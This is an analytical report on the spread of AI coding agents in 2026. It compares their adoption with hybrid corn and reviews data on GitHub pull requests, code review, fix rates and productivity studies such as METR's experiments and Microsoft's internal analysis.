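*Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to see how much new projects matter. In early April 2026, 33,783 of 127,670 older projects had traces of agents, as did 9,190 of 12,794 new ones. Together that is

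(33,783 + 9,190) / (127,670 + 12,794) = 42,973 / 140,464 = 30.6%

Adding the new projects raises the adoption rate from 26.5% to 30.6%, with no change in the old projects. This 4.1-point increase is about as large as the increase from six weeks of old projects adopting agents. If another 12,794 new projects were added with the same adoption rate as the first group, and still no old project changed, the combined rate would be 34.0%.

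New projects make up only 9% of this combined sample. They probably make up a larger share of GitHub as a whole. According to heise, GitHub had 630 million projects in October 2025 and was gaining 230 a minute. That is about 120 million a year, though most are probably small. New users affect counts of people in a similar way. About a fifth of GitHub's 180 million users had joined in the previous year, and almost 80% of new users tried Copilot in their first week.

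A logistic curve fitted to the combined rate for old and new projects would be hard to interpret. Griliches notes that the sum of several logistic curves is usually not logistic, and that the formula works for a total only if the parts develop in similar ways. Old and new projects clearly develop differently. The conversion rate is more relevant to a company with a ten-year-old program, because a high rate among new projects mainly reflects what people choose when they start from nothing.

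### Hybrid corn, earlier AI tools and agents

Adoption speeds are comparable only if they are based on the same kind of measure. Griliches measured the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. This is similar to the share of pull requests made with agents, because both describe how much of the work uses the new method. Counting every farmer who had tried hybrids would have given higher figures. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows that farmers in Iowa planted only a small part of their land with hybrid seed the first time. Counting every project with at least one agent commit can likewise include projects that have barely used agents.

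The table therefore separates shares of work from shares of people or projects. The AI speeds are calculated from figures given earlier, with a ceiling of 100%, and the corn speeds use Griliches's ceilings.

| What spread | Share of what | Period | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares of work** | | | |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | corn acreage | from the mid-1930s | 1.0 |
| Hybrid corn, Alabama | corn acreage | from the late 1940s | 0.5 |
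| AI-written code, United States | Python functions on GitHub | 2022 to end of 2024 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Coding agents | pull requests on GitHub | March to September 2026 | 2.4 |
| **Shares of people or projects** | | | |
| AI tools of any kind | developers in Stack Overflow's surveys | 2023 to 2025 | 0.8 |
| Coding agents | established public projects | October 2025 to May 2026 | 1.5 |
| AI agents at work | developers in Stack Overflow's surveys | 2025 to April 2026 | about 1.2 |

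Agents spread faster than earlier AI tools on both kinds of measure. The gap is larger for shares of work, where agents spread more than twice as fast as AI-written code did up to 2024, when that code came mostly from completion and chat. At a speed of 2.4 a year, a share would rise from 12% to 88% in about 20 months. Hybrid corn in Iowa took four years to make the same rise.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the figure for pull requests covers only six months, and growth may have been unusually fast in those months. EconoTimes reports that activity picked up around June. The corn figures cover most of the transition, including its slower parts. Stack Overflow's surveys may also overstate the speed of agent adoption, because the April 2026 sample is probably biased.

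However, Iowa is a single state that was well suited to hybrid corn, whereas GitHub has users all over the world. A curve for the whole United States would be flatter than Iowa's because the southern states started much later.

### Why agents can spread quickly

Breeders had to develop suitable varieties of hybrid corn for each region, and good ones reached the South only in the mid-1940s. A company can release a coding agent in most countries on the same day, and the agent runs on computers that developers already have.

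Trying an agent is also quick. A developer can give an agent a small task in the morning and a larger one that afternoon, whereas a farmer who tested hybrid seed had to wait until harvest to see the result and until the next spring to plant more.

Many companies already have a contract with a seller. *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that large customers on GitHub's Enterprise plan no longer need a separate subscription to use Copilot's features. Since October 28, they can pay just for the AI credits they use. They no longer have to decide how many seats to buy, which could delay a trial.

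Coding agents also improve as they spread. GitHub linked the faster growth around June to better models, more agent tools and greater use of agents in the cloud, according to EconoTimes, but didn't say how much each contributed. Griliches similarly observed that better corn hybrids could raise the ceiling on adoption, because they made switching profitable on land where earlier hybrids had not. A ceiling estimated from what agents could do in 2026 may therefore be too low for 2028.

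### What slows them down

People still have to decide whether to accept agents' changes, and agents can produce them faster than people can read them. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* says the rapid increase in contributions has strained several open-source communities. GitHub responded with a feature that lets projects limit how many open pull requests some users can have. Such a limit reduces the number of agent pull requests even if agents keep improving.

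So far there is little sign that reviewers are turning away agents' contributions. AI World found that the rejection rate for contributions to critical open-source projects fell as agents' share of contributions rose. Unreviewed contributions could still pile up, though, and a count of rejections would not include them.

Security is another reason for caution. Rojas argues that attackers have more opportunities to target developers' tools because agents open changes so quickly. Companies that handle money or medical records may need to approve each tool before anyone can use it on their code. Such rules probably delay the start of adoption more than they slow it afterward. On a logistic curve, that would change *a* and leave *b* the same.

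Usage billing makes an agent cheaper to try, because there is no seat to buy, but each additional task costs money. Prices may fall. Constantin reports that Microsoft says its new Copilot Fusion system, which chooses a model for each step of a task, came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 Max on an index of coding agents at half the cost. GitHub's capacity may also limit growth, and the company is rebuilding its code storage system so that developers and agents can work on code at the same time.

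### Forecasts that have come due

A good example of a dated forecast comes from hybrid corn. In March 1925, Henry A. Wallace wrote in a farming magazine that no hybrid seed was yet for sale, but that the revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years". Hybrids covered 6% of Iowa's corn acreage ten years later and 90% after 15. Wallace was right about the heart of the Corn Belt, but farmers in Alabama had hardly begun planting hybrids by then. He founded a seed company in 1926, so his forecast was accurate even though he had a commercial interest in hybrid corn.

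Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about AI and code at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", or by September 2025 at the latest. He also said that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, or by March 2026.

The 90% forecast didn't specify whose code it meant. If it meant code everywhere, it was wrong. Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024. Reaching 90% by September 2025 would have required growth of 0.34 log-odds a month, faster than in any of the series above. The Information checked the forecast after six months by asking Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code. A chatbot's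 summary of surveys is weak evidence, but 40% is far below 90%. A startup founder told The Information that 90% might be plausible for the parts of websites and apps that users see.

Amodei may instead have meant Anthropic's code, since he began the forecast with what "we are finding". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed the forecast on this more generous reading seven months after it was made, and concluded that it still hadn't come true. According to Anthropic's later figures, Claude's share of the company's code passed 80% by May 2026 and 90% by September, a year after the deadline.

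The forecast for March 2026 is harder to judge because it used the word "may", and a statement that something may happen isn't refuted just because it didn't. If it was a prediction, it was wrong for code in general. In JetBrains' survey that summer, developers still estimated that they wrote about 27% of their code without AI. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favorable and said AI might well have generated 90% or more of the lines written on March 13, 2026, but offered no measurement. It also pointed out that people were using AI to make programs they would never have written otherwise. AI's share of new code can therefore rise a lot even if people write as much by hand as before.

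Statements about the present can be wrong as well. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later, the company measured the share at only "more than 80%". Cherny, who said he had written no code by hand for over two months, may have assumed that his colleagues worked much the same way. The looser way Anthropic's leaders counted could also explain the difference.

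Claw Times quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week. Daigle projected 14 billion for 2026 if growth stayed linear, but said it wouldn't. GitHub later counted 7.38 billion commits in September alone, more than half of the projected total for the year.

However, these counts probably use different definitions. According to Rojas, GitHub's 2026 report gives 12.9 billion commits for the year to September 2025, rather than about 1 billion. That averages 248 million a week, so 275 million a week would be an increase of 11%, not the 14-fold rise that Claw Times reported.

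## How deep the use goes in ordinary engineering work

Counting adopters doesn't show how much of their work they give to agents. Popular open-source projects that received any pull requests from agents in mid-2025 typically received only one or two in three months. Use has grown a lot since then, but in newer data it still varies widely between projects and between people.

### A few projects get much of the agents' work

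*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests made by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025 in 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars. The average was almost 11 pull requests per repository, but the median was one or two. Since the sample leaves out repositories without any agent pull requests, the median for all popular projects was probably zero.

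The most active projects were often small. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests, compared with 5.6 for medium-sized projects and 6.7 for those with 16 or more contributors. These averages imply a total of about 30,200 pull requests, a fifth more than the study covers, so at least one of them must be too high. Even if all the error is in the figure for small projects, their average would still be about 36. The median for small projects was as low as for the others, so a few very busy repositories must account for most of the difference.

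Another study of the same collection of pull requests, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), includes Devin and Cursor and goes back to December 2024. Only 404 of its 2,807 repositories, or 14%, had ten or more agent pull requests by the end of July 2025.

Raida and Hou also calculated what share of each project's contributors took part in at least one agent pull request, for example by reviewing it. The share was below 5% in 42% of projects, and much higher in small projects than in large ones. Much of that difference follows from team size, because one participant makes up at least 20% of a team of five or fewer but at most about 6% of a team of 16 or more. The contributor count also includes everyone who ever made a commit, many of whom may have left years ago.

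The medians date from when Claude Code had only just become generally available. Robbes and colleagues concluded that developers had built a large proportion of new projects in April 2026 almost entirely with agents.

AI markers are much rarer in important older projects. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in 15 widely used projects and found AI markers on only dozens of commits. Two projects accounted for 73% of the marked commits, and almost half of the projects had none. With so few marked commits, one or two enthusiastic developers could produce that concentration.

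RedMonk's result of less than 1% is far below AI World's 10% for critical open-source projects. But RedMonk covered only 15 projects, counted commits instead of pull requests, and prioritized projects written in C. It also missed markers lost in squash merges. The sample is too small to show how common agents are in critical software, but it shows that some heavily used projects had little or no visible agent work well into 2026.

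### What developers hand over

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of people who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

The gap may be partly because a developer can test an agent's change on a laptop and throw it away if it fails, while a mistake in a production system can interrupt a service for everyone. Many developers also never operate production systems, so the percentage among those who do is probably higher than 20%. The answers also cover chatbots and code completion, and they don't show how much of each task people gave to AI.

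Repository data show a similar pattern of use. Robbes and colleagues found that a large proportion of the commits made with agents added features or fixed bugs, so developers use them for more than chores such as updating documentation. In the December 2026 edition of Amplifying's market report, the share of sampled merged pull requests that changed a test file ranged from 47.5% for Claude Code to 69.2% for Codex.

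Agent use also varies with the kind of software. Amplifying assigned 36% of the agent work it could classify to projects about AI and machine learning, 12% to tools for developers and 6% to finance. In October 2026, agents had marked 42.6% of public pull requests in Swift, a language used mainly for Apple devices, but 16.3% of those in Vue, which developers use for websites. Public projects are a poor guide to private ones here, because companies have little reason to publish some kinds of software, such as a bank's payment system.

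The main figure for the amount of code comes from JetBrains' 2026 survey, in which professional developers put the share written fully by agents at 47% on average. Mittelstand Cafe's *Coding-Agenten schreiben 2026 fast die Hälfte des Codes* (2026) presented this in its headline as agents writing almost half of the code. But the average counts each developer equally, however much code they produce.

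Suppose one developer produces 1,000 lines of code in a month, 90% of them written by agents, and another produces 100, 4% of them written by agents. The average of the two shares is 47%, but agents wrote 904 of the 1,100 lines, or 82%. If heavy users of agents produce more code than others, as seems likely, agents' share of all code is higher than the average that JetBrains reports. Errors in people's estimates could also make that average too high or too low.

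### Seniority, colleagues, company size and country

The best data on who takes up agents inside a company come from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses the company's logs and personnel records from January to April 2026. The researchers knew which engineers could have used Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, and which ones did. Most studies of public repositories can't distinguish people who don't use agents from people who hide their use.

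Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the coding agent in a given week than mid-level engineers, and those one level above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Years at the company made little difference. The Pragmatic Engineer's survey likewise found that the most senior engineers used agents most heavily. One Microsoft engineer suggested that experienced developers are better at dividing up work for an agent and checking the result.

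Colleagues' use of the tool made a much larger difference than seniority. When more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. If 5% of engineers with no recent users around them tried it in a given week, about 14% of those in the higher-use groups would. Engineers may be learning from each other, but those in the same part of a company also do similar work, so they might have started at about the same time anyway.

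Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as retained if they used the tool on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor on more than 60 days in the previous three months had 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version, but 12% to 15% lower odds of staying with it, perhaps because they already had a tool they liked. Engineers who had merged the most code before were more likely to try it and to stay with it.

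There is less evidence about company size. JetBrains' January survey found that Copilot had a higher share in large companies, but that share includes code completion, so it is a poor guide to how much work people give to agents. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who worked in one-person organizations rose from 4% to 10% in a year. Stack Overflow suggests that agents may be helping people to run companies alone, but the survey also reached a different set of people, and a weak job market could have caused the rise too.

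Amplifying's country figures show where each agent's users live, not how common agents are in each country. A large country can have many users even if most of its developers use no agent. The United States accounts for 13.2% of all users with a known location, 19.8% of Devin's and 7.8% of Jules's. Only a minority of users state a location in their public profile, and that share may vary by country. The classifier estimates by Daniotti and colleagues are more informative about rates of use, but they end before most developers had an agent.

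### Merging without a second reader

Developers merge most of the pull requests that agents propose. Amplifying's December 2026 edition gives merge rates of 91.1% for Claude Code, 84.7% for Codex and 67.6% for Copilot among recent pull requests that developers had merged or closed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

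The person who started the agent can often merge its work, so a merge doesn't mean that a colleague checked the code. Studies of code review therefore report very different numbers depending on whose reviews they count.

| Source | Period | What counts | Share of agent pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* | December 2024 to July 2025 | a formal review | 24.2% |
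| *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* | December 2024 to July 2025 | a review or comment from an account other than the author's | 39.7% |
| Amplifying | July 30 to August 28, 2026 | a review by a human other than the author, merged pull requests only | 44% |
| Raida and Hou | May to July 2025 | oversight by exactly one person | 88.7% |

In 78.9% of the pull requests in Raida and Hou's figure, one person both reviewed the agent's work and added commits. Raida and Hou told agents' commits from people's by looking for agents' names, but Codex's name rarely appears on its commits, so some of the commits credited to people probably came from the agent. The 78.9% is therefore weak evidence that developers usually rewrite part of what agents produce.

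Amplifying's 44% comes from 268 pull requests in repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about six points. Amplifying gives no figure for human pull requests in the same repositories, so the 44% doesn't show that agents' work gets less review than people's. A developer may also have read every line before opening the pull request without leaving a record.

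According to Amplifying, people review almost all of the Copilot agent's merged pull requests, but developers merge most of Codex's and Devin's without a second reviewer. The accounts the agents use could explain part of this difference. Copilot's agent opens pull requests under its own account, so the developer who gave it the task counts as a second reviewer if they read the code. Codex uses the developer's account, so the same reading doesn't count as a second review. But Devin also has its own account, so this can't be the whole explanation.

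Devin's reviewed pull requests took a median of 1.8 hours to be merged, compared with 20 minutes for its unreviewed ones. Amplifying suggests that agents whose work gets reviewed are also more likely to include tests, but its own numbers don't fit this well, since Codex has the highest share of pull requests with tests and one of the lowest review rates.

### Who fixes agents' code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests from the first half of 2025 to see how many needed repair. They looked for a later fix in the same repository, within 30 days, that changed at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers and a language model then judged whether the later fix repaired a problem that the original pull request had introduced. A researcher checked a sample of the model's positive judgments and found that 90% were correct.

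In the period with both kinds of data, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference was only about 13 per 1,000 merged pull requests. The study did not count fixes that came after two months or changed only other files. If the human group included some unsigned agent work, the true gap may be a little larger.

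When an agent's work needed fixing, the same agent product opened 69.6% of the fixes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. People's share was 38.4% for Codex but only 5% for Copilot. Even when an agent opened the fix, a person may well have noticed the bug and told the agent to repair it. The figures measure who wrote the repair, which is only part of maintaining code.

Fixes are also only some of the later changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study of 508 agent-written files, which found that people made 83.2% of all commits to them. Unsigned agent commits may have inflated that share, but it suggests that people kept working on the code agents had written.

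### Experiments on whether agents save time

A company can use agents every day without getting more done. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on this between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later update (METR, 2026).

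Random assignment is the strongest design for showing cause because it should make tasks with and without AI equally hard on average. But the result applies to a few people who knew their projects very well and to models that are now several generations old, so by December 2026 it is mainly of historical interest.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new one (−15% to +9%), though both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the spread of agents had affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some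 tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time.

The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also made people less willing to give up AI. Time became harder to measure too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot compares two models on a single task, it can't show how much faster either group was than people without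 AI, or whether the same gain would appear in ordinary work.

### Why developers' own estimates are higher

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast. The median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

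Speed and value can differ because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, but the researcher might not have built it at all. METR (2026) also analyzed AI use in general. Even if Claude cuts the time for the tasks people use it for by 80%, total output would rise by only about 17% under a standard economic assumption, because those tasks are a small part of all work.

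Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

There are other reasons to doubt the survey answers. Participants in the 2025 experiment overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

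### Projects before and after Cursor

Researchers can also compare the output of projects before and after they adopt an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

The comparison uses difference-in-differences. If Cursor projects go from 100 to 130 commits a month while similar projects go from 100 to 120, the method attributes ten of the 30 additional commits to Cursor. This is valid only if both groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor. The researchers could test this for the months before adoption, and they found similar trends in the two groups.

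| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (could be due to chance) |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of the code | +7.0% (could be due to chance) |
| Warnings from a program that checks code | +30.3% |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% |

The average gains in commits and lines of code came from a short burst of activity. Commits were 55% higher in the first month and 14.5% higher in the second, and then both gains disappeared. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, but larger programs naturally have more of both. When He and colleagues accounted for code size, the effect on complexity shrank to about 9% and the effect on warnings disappeared.

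He and colleagues think that harder-to-maintain code slowed the projects down, but by their own estimate complexity would have to triple to cancel out the whole gain. People giving up on Cursor probably explains more of the slowdown, since projects continued to produce more code in months when developers were still editing the settings file. Some teams may also have set up Cursor because they were about to start a large piece of work, which would produce a burst of code just after setup even if Cursor had no effect. Tests on earlier months can't rule that out.

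### Output at Microsoft and other companies

The gain lasted longer at Microsoft. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of coworkers who used neither. The engineers merged 24% more than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The difference was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline that could be due to chance. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect.

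All of these engineers could already use Copilot in their editors, including as an agent, so the 24% is the effect of adding a command-line agent, not of AI as a whole. The engineers also chose to start early, and more reluctant colleagues might gain less. Agents also make it easy to split one change into several pull requests, so more pull requests may not mean more work was done.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. This method removes differences between people, but an engineer who spends most of a week on holiday or in meetings uses the tools less and merges less, which makes the tools look more effective than they are. The same weakness affects the finding that Copilot CLI raised output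 by 25% and Claude Code by 11%. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happens after code is written, using records of 300 million work events from 718 companies, including code changes and calendar entries. They compared companies that adopted AI at different times and found that agents raised coding productivity more than they raised the companies' software output. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study covers many more workplaces than METR's experiments or the Microsoft study, but a company that adopts agents may change its staff or goals at the same time, which could also affect output. The result helps explain how a developer can correctly report saving hours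 on a task while the company releases little more software than before.
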